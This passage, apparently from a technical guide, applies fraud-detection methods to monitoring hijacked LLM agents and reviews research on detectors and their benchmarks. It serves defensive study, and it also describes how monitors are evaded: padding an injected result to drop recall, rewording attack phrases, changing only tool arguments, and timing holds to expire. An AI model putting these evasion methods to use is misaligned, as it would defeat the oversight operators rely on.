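| Sudden high usage | 85% | $6,938 |
| Thirteen hand-built methods combined | 88% | $6,557 |
| Learned system | 91% | $5,403 |
| Learned system and hand-built methods | 91% | $5,078 |

The learned system cost about 18% less than the hand-built methods, which had taken several person-months to develop. Costs varied by roughly $500 between test runs, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain. A detector that simply looked for a jump in usage did surprisingly well, but Fawcett and Provost warn that it tends to annoy the best customers, which their $5 figure doesn't account for.

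The third row shows the risk of relying on fixed rules alone. If someone makes a call in New York and another in Los Angeles 20 minutes later, two people are probably using the account. Checks for overlapping calls or impossible journeys were rarely wrong when they fired, but many days of fraud contained neither. The invoice agent's rule about paying only account numbers from the supplier lookup is similarly reliable but won't catch everything.

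An operator could apply the same three stages to the invoice agent. The operator would first attack a test copy of the agent and learn what separates the attacked sessions from ordinary ones. One indicator might be a payment within a week of a change in bank details. The operator would then measure how often each supplier normally triggers that indicator, and finally combine it with others.

The operator would also have to reset the threshold for live work, where harmful sessions are far rarer than in a test set with 20% attacks. Fawcett and Provost varied the share of fraudulent account-days between 25% and 1%, and compared a detector with a fixed threshold to one whose threshold they retuned for each share. The detector with the fixed threshold cost more, and the gap grew as the share moved further from the original 20%.

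### Comparing an account with its peers

An account's own history cannot explain a change that affects everybody, such as Christmas shopping. Peer-group analysis, which Bolton and Hand had introduced in 2001, deals with this by comparing each account with others that have behaved like it in the past. Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, adapted it to credit cards with the help of four banks:

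1. Summarise each account's recent days in three numbers: the average amount spent, the number of transactions, and how widely the spending is spread over types of shop.
2. Compare these summaries over several past periods and choose the k accounts most similar to the target account. These are its peers.
3. Every midnight, calculate how far the target is from its peers' current behaviour.
4. Flag the account if the distance passes a threshold.

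The distance is √((y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ)), where y holds the target's three numbers, μ holds the peers' averages, and C describes how much the peers' numbers vary and how they rise and fall together. With a single metric, the distance is the number of standard deviations between the target and the peer average.

Suppose a company runs ten invoice agents, and one of them handles 14,000 sessions on the last day of the month. If it normally handles 10,000 a day with a standard deviation of 500, that day is 8 standard deviations above its own mean. But if the other nine average 13,800 that day with a standard deviation of 400, the agent is only half a standard deviation above its peers, and no alert is needed.

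Peer-group analysis compares each account with its own set of peers on the same day, whereas Anderson and colleagues' tests on programs used shared profiles. Weston and colleagues note that an organisation can also choose peers in advance, for example by grouping employees with the same job.

Fraud on a peer's account can distort the comparison. It may make the peers' behaviour look so varied that a second fraud goes unnoticed, or shift their average so far that an innocent account stands out. As a remedy, Weston and colleagues use only the 75% of peers that are closest to their own peer groups that day. They also measure how well each group has tracked its target in the past, because some accounts have no good peers. Their method ignores inactive accounts, so operators would need another way to notice that an agent had stopped working.

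Peer-group analysis has two further problems when applied to agents. A bank can pick peers from a huge number of accounts, but the company has only nine other invoice agents, and discarding a quarter of them leaves about seven, too few to estimate reliably how three metrics vary together. The more serious problem is that the ten agents probably use the same model and tools. If a faulty update or a compromised tool changes all of them at once, as seldom happens with cardholders, each still resembles its peers and none triggers an alert. The operator should therefore keep each agent's own profile as well, and could apply peer-group analysis to suppliers, who are more numerous and less alike.

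### Few checks, late labels and biased samples

Running such a system raises problems that a laboratory test can easily leave out. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how card monitoring works in practice, based on an industrial partner's system. The researchers, one of whom worked for the payments company Worldline, tested their ideas on more than 75 million online purchases, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent.

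Investigators can phone the holders of only a few cards a day. The researchers assumed 100, with their partner's agreement. They therefore judge a detector by its precision, the share of those 100 cards that turn out to be fraudulent, rather than by how well it ranks all transactions. When fraud is rare, even a perfect detector has low precision. If only 50 cards are fraudulent and the investigators find 40 of them, precision is 40%, but the maximum was 50%, so the detector achieved 80% of what was possible. The invoice agent's team can check 18 sessions a day, so its maximum precision is 56% (10/18) if 10 sessions are harmful and 6% if only one is. An operator who sees precision fall should find out whether the monitor has become worse or attacks have become rarer.

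For all other transactions, the bank learns late whether they were fraudulent. Customers dispute some payments when they read their statements, and the bank counts the rest as genuine after a set period, for example a month. This delay makes detectors worse. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared a model trained on eight days of purchases, with labels a week old, against an idealised model that no bank could build, which had correct labels for every purchase up to the present. The idealised model did better.

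Some harmful agent sessions are never labelled as harmful because nobody reports them. If the invoice agent pays a thief instead of a supplier, the supplier will probably ask for the money within weeks, but if the agent sends a list of suppliers' bank details to a stranger, there may be no complaint. Counting undisputed sessions as harmless would then train the monitor to treat leaks as normal. It would also overstate the monitor's recall. Suppose the monitor catches 6 of 10 harmful sessions, a supplier's complaint reveals one more, and the other three are never discovered. The operator would calculate a recall of 6/7, or 86%, when the true figure is 60%.

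Money laundering is a better comparison than card fraud in this respect. Bolton and Hand write that it can take years to establish that a transfer was part of a laundering scheme, and that investigators may never identify all the transfers involved. They also mention the pessimistic view that only incompetent launderers get caught. If that is true, a monitor trained on confirmed cases would mainly learn to recognise incompetent launderers.

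The labels that arrive quickly come from a biased sample, because investigators check only what the detector flags. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried a standard correction, which gives less weight to cases that were more likely to be selected. This made the detector less precise, because the cases most likely to be selected were also the most likely to be fraud. They got better results by training one model on the investigators' recent findings and another on the older, more complete labels, then averaging the two probabilities. This method identified fraudulent cards more precisely than a single model trained on all the labels.

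Averaging also helped when behaviour changed. Cardholders shop differently during holidays, and fraudsters change their methods. To imitate a sudden change, the researchers joined non-consecutive months of data. Precision fell by 7.7% for the averaged models and by 12.5% for the model with only the older labels. The invoice agent's operator could use the same approach, but 18 checks a day produce only 270 recent labels in 15 days. The main experiment used labels from up to 1,500 cards.

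A random sample of sessions would avoid the bias, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider such checks unrealistic because every check on a probably genuine payment takes time away from checking a suspicious one. If the invoice agent's team checked two random sessions a day for 60 days and found nothing, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 2.5% of sessions were harmful, which is too imprecise to test the suspected rate of 0.1%. It makes more sense to check every instance of a rare and dangerous action. The agent changes suppliers' bank details only several times a week, so staff can check every change by phone. This would label every change, including those the monitor had classified as normal.

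### Graded responses

Card systems require more certainty to block a payment than to alert an investigator. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, blocking rules deny some payments immediately, so these rules must raise very few false alarms. The system authorises other suspicious payments and then alerts an investigator, who phones the cardholder and blocks the card if the cardholder confirms the fraud.

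An agent's operator can choose among four responses: allow the action, ask someone to confirm it, hold it for investigation, or block it. The earlier calculation of when an alert is worth opening extends to all of them. Suppose that a fraudulent payment costs $5,000 and that the responses have these invented properties:

| Response | Cost of using it | Share of fraud losses prevented | Cheapest when the chance of fraud is |
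|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Nothing | None | Below 0.17% |
| Ask a clerk to confirm | $5 | 60% | 0.17% to 1% |
| Hold and investigate | $20 | 90% | 1% to 26% |
| Block | $200 if the payment was genuine | All | Above 26% |

Each boundary is the chance of fraud at which two neighbouring responses have the same expected cost. For example, asking a clerk costs $5 and saves 60% of $5,000, or $3,000, if the payment is fraudulent, so it is worthwhile once the chance of fraud exceeds 5/3,000, or about 0.17%. Without this milder option, the operator could only allow or block the payment, and should not block it until the chance of fraud reached about 3.8%, which is about 23 times higher.

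For the invoice agent, the four levels might look like this:

- **Allow** a payment to a supplier's usual account for an amount in its usual range.
- **Ask for confirmation** of an unusually large payment to the usual account.
- **Hold** the first payment after a change of bank details until someone has telephoned the supplier.
- **Block** a payment to an account that received money in a confirmed fraud.

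The last rule has a precedent in telephone fraud. Bolton and Hand report that after a phone company disconnects a fraudster's account, the fraudster will often call the same numbers from another account. After a confirmed fraud, it is therefore worth checking whether any of the company's agents have paid the same recipient account.

Confirmation works only if the person who answers reads the request carefully, and a clerk who receives hundreds of requests may approve them all unread. If confirmation prevents only 10% of losses instead of 60%, it is never the cheapest response, and the operator should go straight from allowing a payment to holding it. The request must also reach someone the attacker doesn't control, because a fraudster who has taken over a supplier's mailbox will confirm the new bank details by email.

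A hold needs a rule for what happens when nobody reviews it in time. If the system then releases the payment, an attacker can submit it on a Friday evening and wait for the review period to run out. If the system cancels the payment, the hold acts as a block and needs the stricter threshold used for blocks. Some agent actions need a hold where a card system would only send an alert. A phone company can credit a customer for fraudulent calls, but nobody can recall a list of bank details once an agent has emailed it.

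Attackers will also adapt to a fixed limit. Bolton and Hand describe how a 1970 law required American banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, and how launderers responded by splitting larger sums into smaller deposits. One countermeasure is to add up everything that enters an account in a short period, such as a day. If the invoice agent's operator holds only payments above $5,000, a hijacked agent could send one recipient ten payments of $4,900 in a day, and none would be held. Applying the same limit to each recipient's daily total would stop the second payment.

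### When an agent does the shopping

An AI agent that buys things for a customer disturbs several of the signals that card monitoring relies on, including location. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give the example of a rule that assigns a fraud score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after one on a different continent. A customer might buy lunch in Brussels while an agent on an American server orders a book for her. If the bank mistakes the server's location for hers, the order would trigger the rule.

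Time of day also becomes less useful. The best single monitor for cloned phones looked for evening calls by customers who didn't normally make them, but an agent waiting for a price to drop may buy at any hour. An agent might also split a grocery order among the five cheapest shops, which would change the number of transactions and possibly the spread over types of shop. Weston and colleagues use both of these numbers, along with a third, to summarise an account.

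Online shops can recognise returning customers by their device and by how they browse. An agent running on a provider's servers may look the same for thousands of customers, so the device does not identify the buyer, and blocking it could turn away all of them. The agent may also go straight to checkout and finish in seconds, much like a script that tests stolen card numbers.

The goods, the amount and the delivery address should still help detect fraud, since the customer still decides what to buy. A bank could also keep a separate profile for purchases made by agents, if the payment record reliably identifies those purchases. Otherwise a thief could label his purchases as an agent's to get looser limits.

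Disputes would also become harder to interpret. When a customer denies having ordered something, a thief may have used the card, or the agent may have misunderstood the request. If the bank records both as fraud, it will train its detector on the agent's mistakes as though they were thefts.

### Loss, complaints and case histories

Fraud teams can put a price on most of their errors. Fawcett and Provost ranked eight detectors using only two costs, $5 for each false alarm and $0.40 for each minute of fraudulent airtime. A fraudulent payment by an agent can also be priced, but a leaked supplier list or a wrongly deleted record has no obvious price. The boundaries between the four responses are therefore partly a matter of judgement, and the operator should test whether they still make sense if the assumed loss is ten times higher or lower.

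Banks also have customers who check their statements and want their money back. Outside payments, few people can notice what an agent did wrong. An operator can create some of this scrutiny, for example by automatically notifying suppliers of every change to their details, using the contact information from before the change.

The third advantage is a long record of confirmed cases. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, the 75 million purchases in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data contain about 150,000 frauds, while an agent operator may have a handful of confirmed attacks. Fraud departments also share little of their experience. Bolton and Hand point out that publishing detection methods in detail would help criminals evade them, and that companies do not release their data.

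Simulated attacks can fill part of the gap, but a detector may learn to recognise the simulation. Fawcett and Provost had a similar problem with real data. Their program found that a cell site recorded as 0 was a very strong sign of fraud, but the zeros appeared because the phone company's staff sometimes erased or replaced fields in the call record when refunding a customer. Fawcett and Provost found five or six such misleading values and removed the affected records. If every simulated attack on the invoice agent uses the same test supplier, a detector trained on those attacks could learn to flag that supplier, score perfectly in testing and then fail on a real attack.

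## Benchmark tests of detectors on agent traces

Researchers mostly test agent detectors on simulated attacks. They have an agent carry out tasks in an artificial office, clinic or home, plant attacks in some sessions and count how many the detector flags. Scores above 0.9 are common. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven such evaluations and ran further tests. Their results suggest that much of the detectors' success comes from how researchers build the data.

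### Learning the order and conditions of tool calls

*TraceAegis* learns a profile from normal traces in four steps:

1. A gateway between the agent and its tools records each call and its result. The method needs no access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.
2. An algorithm sorts the tools into levels by the order in which the agent uses them. Tools that the agent can use in either order share a level.
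3. The algorithm splits each trace into short chains that run down through the levels. If the invoice agent reads an email, looks up the supplier, pays part of the invoice and passes the rest to a clerk, the two chains are "read, look up, pay" and "read, look up, pass to clerk".
4. A language model summarises the conditions under which each chain occurs. For a clinic agent, one such rule is that knee or arm pain leads to a referral to orthopaedics.

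The detector flags a session that contains an unknown chain of calls, or a known chain whose conditions don't hold. A payment without a lookup is an unknown chain. If the clinic agent sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist, the order of calls is normal but the chain's conditions don't hold.

The researchers built two simulated agents, one for clinic triage and one for company purchasing, and collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces from each. Half the abnormal traces had an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and half had a familiar sequence with something wrong in the content. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, the detector had 96% recall and 97% precision on the clinic traces. When the researchers asked the same model to judge the traces directly, recall was 78%. The detector's precision fell to 72% with the smaller Gemma-3-27B.

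About half of the test set was abnormal, so a precision of 97% implies roughly 10 false alarms on 300 normal traces, a false-alarm rate of 3.3%. At that rate, the detector would raise about 330 false alerts a day on the invoice agent, against 9 or 10 true ones.

Splitting traces into chains contributes most of the accuracy. Without it, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.95 to 0.50 with one model and from 0.97 to 0.76 with another. In one case, the language model merged visits to three hospital departments into one muddled rule and left out one of the departments.

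The researchers also tried the system at a technology company, where testers attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. It detected 132 of 140 sessions with a disturbed sequence of calls, a recall of 94%. Recall doesn't measure how many normal sessions would raise alerts.

By design, new data can add relationships between tools to the profile but never remove them. If the baseline window contains an undetected attack, that attack's order of calls stays acceptable until someone rebuilds the profile.

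### Turning a session into a graph

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trains detectors on examples of both harmless and attacked sessions. The sessions use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The method has four steps:

1. Each tool call becomes a point in a graph.
2. Lines join consecutive calls. They also join two calls if text from the first call's result turns up in the second call's arguments, as when an account number passes from the supplier lookup to the payment.
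3. Each point gets a numerical description. One version uses only metadata: the tool's name, a code computed from the arguments and the length of the response. Another uses a sentence encoder, which turns the text of the arguments and the response into numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers.
4. A graph neural network adjusts each point's numbers according to its neighbours, combines all the points and classifies the session.

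The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions. Most of the information useful for detecting attacks was in the text. Detectors that used only metadata reached an AUROC of 0.64, while the best graph network that also used the text reached 0.917. A similar network without connections between calls reached 0.896, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.975 on the same text features without a graph.

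The 0.975 may be inflated because all the attacked sessions come from one language model, while the harmless ones come from eight. A detector could partly be recognising the model's writing style. Zavrak confirmed that metadata doesn't identify the model but could not rule out that the text does. On a second dataset, with 2,084 tools and shorter sessions, the best AUROC was 0.784.

The high share of attacks in RAS-Eval also inflated the graph network's average precision. It reached 0.974, but about 86% of the sessions were attacks, so scoring sessions at random would have given about 0.86.

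The results for different kinds of attack are more worrying for an operator who wants to protect payments. In one test run, the detector caught 87% of sessions in which the attacker had changed both the arguments and the results of tool calls, but only 21 of 57 (37%) when just the arguments had changed. Replacing one account number with another changes only the arguments, and it barely alters the sentence encoder's output. The earlier rule that payments go only to account numbers from the supplier lookup would catch this more reliably.

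Abbasi and colleagues call Zavrak's detector MCPShield, but another system has the same name. *MCPShield* (2026) describes a layer that probes third-party tools before an agent uses them. Its tests covered six attack scenarios and six language models. The layer checks tools, whereas Zavrak's detector checks finished sessions, so their results are not comparable.

### Splitting the data by task

Researchers train a detector on one part of the data and test it on the rest. If they split the sessions at random, the same tasks appear in both parts. This makes the test easier when each task uses its own small set of tools, because the detector can memorise which tools go with which label.

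Zavrak measured how much detectors gain from memorising tasks by comparing a random split with a task-disjoint one, in which no task appears in both the training and test sets. With metadata alone, AUROC fell from 0.898 on the random split to 0.640 on the task-disjoint one, so more than half of the detector's apparent advantage over guessing came from memorised tasks. With text, AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.891.

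A task-disjoint split doesn't guarantee a hard test. Abbasi and colleagues used one on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic traces, and found no clear drop in performance. All tasks in an AgentDrift domain share the same tools, so even a new task involves only familiar ones. The split has to keep whatever will be new in live use out of the training data. For the invoice agent, that might be new suppliers, which appear all the time, or new tools, which appear less often.

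### A detector for home devices

Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues (2025), in *AegisMCP*, also use graphs, but without reading the content of messages. Their detector runs on a small computer in the home and watches an agent that controls devices such as locks, cameras and lights. It records three kinds of event: the installation of a new tool server, a call to a tool, and a connection to an outside address. Every 10 seconds it builds a graph of the latest events and scores them on several signals:

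- how unusual the connections in the graph are
- the shape of the session, such as the length of the chain of calls and whether an installation came shortly before
- whether this kind of connection is new or hasn't occurred recently
- simple attributes, such as the number of bytes sent

A weighted sum of these scores triggers a mild or a serious alert. In one test attack, the agent reads a configuration file, summarises it, writes a harmless log entry as cover and then posts the summary to an outside address. Each call is legitimate by itself, so the detector has to recognise the combination.

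Zhan and colleagues simulated one to two days of household activity, with attacks in 10% of the sessions. They set each detector's threshold to allow at most 2% false positives on separate validation data.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| AegisMCP | 0.985 | 55.7% |
| Network traffic only | 0.975 | 12.7% |
| Sequence of tool calls | 0.944 | 22.8% |
| Graph network with relation types | 0.828 | 32.9% |
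| Plain graph network | 0.735 | 0% |

The traffic detector's AUROC is almost as high as AegisMCP's, but its recall is less than a quarter as high. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, and most of them would produce far more false alarms than a household could tolerate. Part of the gap in recall may come from the choice of thresholds, since the traffic detector raised no false alarms in the test and could perhaps have used a lower threshold.

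The labels are a more serious weakness. Zhan and colleagues used rules to label sessions as attacks, and one rule covers sessions that install a new server and then call its tools. AegisMCP's signals include how recently a server was installed. The detector may therefore have partly learned the labelling rule, and nobody knows how well it would detect attacks that the rule misses.

The detector scores each 10-second window in well under a second, but only after the window ends. A thief who gets the agent to unlock the front door could be inside before the alert arrives.

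### Training a small model to find the faulty step

*TrajAD* aims to find the step at which a run went wrong, so that the agent can return to the step before it and try again. Training it requires examples with known faults, which its researchers produced as follows:

1. Take a correct run from an existing collection.
2. Insert a fault at a chosen step, such as a wrong tool, a pointless loop or a signal that the task is already finished.
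3. Have a language model write the rest of the run as if the fault had happened.
4. Record the chosen step as the correct answer.

The dataset contains 63,484 agent runs, half of them faulty. People who checked a sample of 500 agreed with the labelled fault type in 96% of cases and with the labelled location in 94.5%. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to read a run and report whether it is normal and, if not, which step is faulty.

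The trained model had an F1 score of 82%, compared with 70% for the best untrained model. Its advantage in locating faults was larger, with 54% correct against 9%. A correct answer had to give the right step and roughly match the content of the fault. The researchers added the second condition because some models had reached about 71% on step numbers alone, often by guessing.

They also left one of the five domains, tasks for simulated robots, out of the training data. Detection in that domain fell only from 84% to 83%, but the share of correct locations fell from 53% to 38%. More data and a larger model didn't reliably help. The best F1 score, 85%, came from training on about 50,000 runs, and a model twice the size did worse.

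These faults are mistakes rather than attacks, so the results don't show whether the model would detect a prompt injection. A language model also wrote the end of every faulty run, and its style may have made some of those runs easier to identify. Returning to an earlier step is a good remedy for a pointless loop, but it won't reverse a payment.

### Checking calls against an automaton

Praetor, one of the systems that Abbasi and colleagues examined, works more like a declared profile. It checks calls against an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them, and checks their arguments against conditions called guards. For the invoice agent, it could enforce the earlier rules about lookups and account numbers. The agent could enter the state "paid" only from "supplier known", and a guard on that move would check the account number. Staff can read such a profile and correct it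 by hand, whether a person wrote it or a program derived it from past traces.

Praetor's evaluation is the only one of the eleven with attackers who adapt to the detector. It also includes a test in which 20% of the tools are new, but that test uses only harmless sessions. The harmless sessions and the attacks come from different benchmarks, so the two sets may differ in ways unrelated to the attacks.

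Agent-Sentry also has a declared part, since its staged checks combine a classifier with a list of allowed values. Attacks made up 39% of its main test set and 81% of another. Agent-Sentry kept all sessions for the same user task in the same part of the data split, which avoids the memorisation that Zavrak found.

### What rare attacks do to a good score

Abbasi and colleagues looked for studies up to September 2026 that detect compromised or abnormal agents from their traces, and acknowledge that they may have missed some. In the test sets that mixed harmless and harmful cases, between 16% and 86% were attacks or anomalies. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share, and six had no test on data from a second source.

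To measure what such tests leave out, Abbasi and colleagues compared several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions covering 103 tools and five domains, including email, banking and medicine. Most of the detectors were simple ones they trained themselves, setting each threshold to flag 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data. The exception in the table is AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that needs no training. It uses a language model to compare each action with the user's request, and it applies its own decision rule. The last column gives each detector's calculated precision when 2% of sessions are attacks.

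| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Ten general features, such as session length | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Combined | The same features and a count of each tool | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence | The same features and the order of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Text | Words in arguments and results | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | At least 77% |
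| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | The user's request and the agent's actions | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |

The combined detector has an AUROC of 0.879 but raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At the 0.1% prevalence assumed for the invoice agent, the detector's precision would be 0.4%, and it would raise about 1,900 false alerts a day.

A detector's precision depends on the kind of harmless sessions in the test as well as the number of attacks. The combined detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A vendor could therefore triple its advertised precision by testing on ordinary sessions instead of hard negatives.

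### Monitors that read a model's activations

Some monitors read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. This requires access to the model itself, which operators usually lack when they rent a model through an outside service. Gao tested in four settings whether such monitors can support a usable alarm. The table gives the results for monitors that combine activations with visible text, using thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 5% and 10%.

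| Setting | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Recall at 5% | Recall at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| LASR | Whether the model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | Whether the agent will carry out an injected instruction | 0.799 | 3% | 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web task will fail | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

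Gao required 80% recall at both limits, and no monitor achieved it. The AgentDojo figure of 58% was measured at twice the intended false-alarm rate.

In the web setting, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases to calibrate on, which was too few for either limit, so he set no threshold. There were no false alarms as a result, but he doesn't count this as a success.

With a 5% limit, activations raised recall from 38% to 64% on high-stakes inputs and from 61% to 72% on refusals, compared with monitors that read only text. They brought no improvement on AgentDojo, but that test used one small model and had only 38 cases with an unsafe run, two fewer than Gao had planned for, so it is weak evidence against activation monitors in general.

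An average can also hide where the alarms occur. With the 5% limit on AgentDojo, every correct detection came from tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program. The text-only monitor had a false-alarm rate of 14% on those tasks and 3% overall. A company that uses one threshold for several agents should therefore check each agent's false-alarm rate.

Gao also retrained the refusal monitor to perform well at low false-alarm rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. This shows that the monitor with the highest AUROC can be the worse alarm. A similar attempt for the 5% limit failed.

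### Why unseen tools break learned detectors

Tool coverage is the share of observed tool calls that use a tool present in the training data. If 40% of the invoice agent's calls read mail, 40% look up suppliers and 20% post payments, replacing the payment tool with a new one lowers coverage to 80%. Replacing the supplier database as well lowers it to 40%.

Abbasi and colleagues reduced coverage on AgentDrift step by step by hiding the names of randomly chosen tools during testing. At full coverage, the sequence detector ranked sessions best, followed by the combined and then the behavioural detector. The order changed somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage. With no known tools, it had reversed completely:

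- The behavioural detector stayed at an AUROC of 0.830, because it doesn't use tool names.
- The combined detector fell from 0.879 to 0.787.
- The sequence detector fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%.

The combined detector multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Before training, the software rescales each tool count so that zero represents the average. A session that uses only unknown tools has a raw count of zero for every known tool, which is below average, so these counts always contribute the same large amount to the detector's total. In tests that left a whole domain out of the training data, this amount was enough to raise an estimated 10% chance of attack to about 40%.

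All such sessions get the same constant, so it can't change their ranking, which now depends only on the behavioural features. Training had tuned the weights of those features to work together with the tool counts, so by themselves they rank sessions worse than a detector that never used tool counts.

The sequence detector has a placeholder for unknown tools. No training session contained an unknown tool, so training never gave the placeholder a useful value, and the detector's output for it is close to arbitrary.

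Dropout, which hides part of the input during training, mostly fixed this. Abbasi and colleagues replaced 20% of the tool names with the placeholder while training the sequence detector. The detector then scored 0.794 instead of 0.674 when none of the tools were known, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage. At full coverage, it did no worse than before. For the combined detector, they added a copy of the training data with every tool count set to zero, which brought it almost level with the behavioural detector. Dropout adds little work to training, so it is worth using for any detector trained on tool names.

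One detector reads each step as text, so it treats a new tool name like any other text, but this doesn't solve the problem of setting a threshold. When Abbasi and colleagues held out a whole domain, the detector still ranked sessions well, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three domains, and its recall fell to 35% and 62% in the other two. Adjusting the threshold so that the detector flagged the usual share of 200 unlabelled sessions only partly helped.

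The reversal may be weaker in practice. AgentDrift's domains share no tools, which is an extreme case, and a similar test on recorded AgentDojo runs didn't consistently reproduce the reversal between the combined and behavioural detectors.

An attacker could also exploit the features a detector relies on when tool names don't help. On AgentDrift, the behavioural features depended heavily on the length of tool results, which tended to be shorter in attacked sessions. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the result that carried the injected instruction. The combined detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%, and the sequence detector's fell to zero. They did not check whether the longer injections would still fool an agent, but padding a text takes an attacker almost no effort.

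### From one benchmark to another

Abbasi and colleagues then tested the AgentDrift-trained detectors on recorded AgentDojo runs of five commercial models, which included 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 harmless ones. Every trained detector had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. At its original threshold, the combined detector flagged 22.4% of the harmless sessions and 22.5% of the hijacked ones.

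The same kinds of detector scored AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.996 on AgentDojo when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the benchmark itself isn't too hard for them. The text detector scored highest, at 0.996, but reached only 0.52 on AgentDojo when trained on AgentDrift.

Accidental clues in the text explain how the detector could do so well on each benchmark separately. In AgentDrift's training data, the token "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary harmless sessions and 5% of attacked ones, because the generator used a different template for each category. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appears in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no harmless one. Searching for those phrases gives an AUROC of 0.998, but an attacker could evade the search by rewording them.

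AlignmentCheck did much better, reaching 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial model. It doesn't read tool results, so it has no access to the injected phrases and has to judge whether each action serves the user's request. These scores may be somewhat too high, because Meta had evaluated the same instructions on AgentDojo.

The monitor's alerts would still be mostly false. With Llama, it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17% of harmless ones, for a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude, it flagged only 4% of harmless sessions, and precision rose to 32%. On AgentDrift, however, the Claude version flagged 31% of harmless sessions, and its precision was 5%, so an operator can't assume that a better model will fix the false alerts. The monitor also checks every action, so monitoring the invoice agent would take about 60,000 extra model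 calls a day.

### What synthetic traces can and cannot show

Synthetic traces are most useful for showing how a detector fails. TrajAD inserted a fault at a known step in each run. Abbasi and colleagues could hide tool names without changing anything else, which let them trace the false alarms to inputs that the training data did not cover. A detector that fails on crude, repetitive attacks will probably also miss careful ones.

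A high score is harder to interpret, because the detector may have learned patterns that come from how the data was generated. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders use the same templates for attacks and hard negatives, vary the wording of attacks and publish the scripts that generate the data. They compared only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction. The two differ in their tools, attacks and definition of a hijacked session, so the researchers can't tell from this experiment which difference caused the failure.

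Synthetic traces also can't provide an operator's false-positive rate, because their harmless sessions won't include the invoice agent's more unusual suppliers. Most test sets are also too small to measure this rate precisely. The text detector flagged none of AgentDrift's 825 harmless test sessions, but its true false-positive rate could still be about 0.4%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the detector's precision could then be as low as about 15%.

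### How to test a detector

Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations for evaluations:

1. Report precision at a fixed threshold for stated attack rates, such as 1% to 10%, and not only AUROC. Also report average precision, adjusted to the same rates.
2. Describe the harmless sessions, and give the false-positive rate for each type and the recall for each kind of attack.
3. Report tool coverage, and include a test with many new tools.
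4. Set thresholds without using the test data, and use dropout if new tools are likely.
5. Compare the detector with a simple text classifier, which reveals accidental clues, and vary anything an attacker controls, such as the length of a result.
6. When testing on a second benchmark, also train a detector on that benchmark to check that the task is learnable. State how failed attacks are labelled.
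7. Test ready-made monitors in the same way, including their own decision rules.

The suggested range of 1% to 10% is too high for the invoice agent. Its operator should recalculate precision for 0.1%, using a false-positive rate from the agent's own sessions. Abbasi and colleagues likewise advise security teams to check a detector's threshold on local traffic before trusting its alerts.

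## How new models and tools change what is normal

The invoice agent's alert limit of 12 tool calls per session is 3 standard deviations above its average of 6. Suppose the operator switches to a new model that needs an average of 11 calls for the same work, with a standard deviation of 3. If the counts are normally distributed, about 37% of ordinary sessions would exceed the limit, triggering about 3,700 alerts a day.

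A model that makes fewer calls causes the opposite problem, because the existing limit becomes too loose. If the new model averages 4 calls with a standard deviation of 1, a hijacked session could make 12 calls without raising an alert, even though 12 is 8 standard deviations above the new average. Staff may never notice this problem, since it doesn't produce anything as obvious as 3,700 alerts by mid-morning.

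### Where changes come from

A change of model is only one reason an agent's ordinary behaviour may shift. The system prompt in this table is the set of standing instructions the model receives before each task.

| Source | Example for the invoice agent | How the operator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The company moves to a newer model | Its own release records |
| Silent provider update | The provider alters the model behind an unchanged name | Regular test prompts |
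| System prompt | A new instruction to double-check amounts | The prompt's version history |
| Tools | The supplier database gains a search function | A saved copy of the tool's description and past behaviour |
| Memory | A stored note that one supplier sends duplicates | Rerunning a session with the memory cleared |
| Users' habits | Clerks start forwarding whole email threads | The length and form of requests |
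| Task mix | More invoices in foreign currencies | Counts of each type of invoice |

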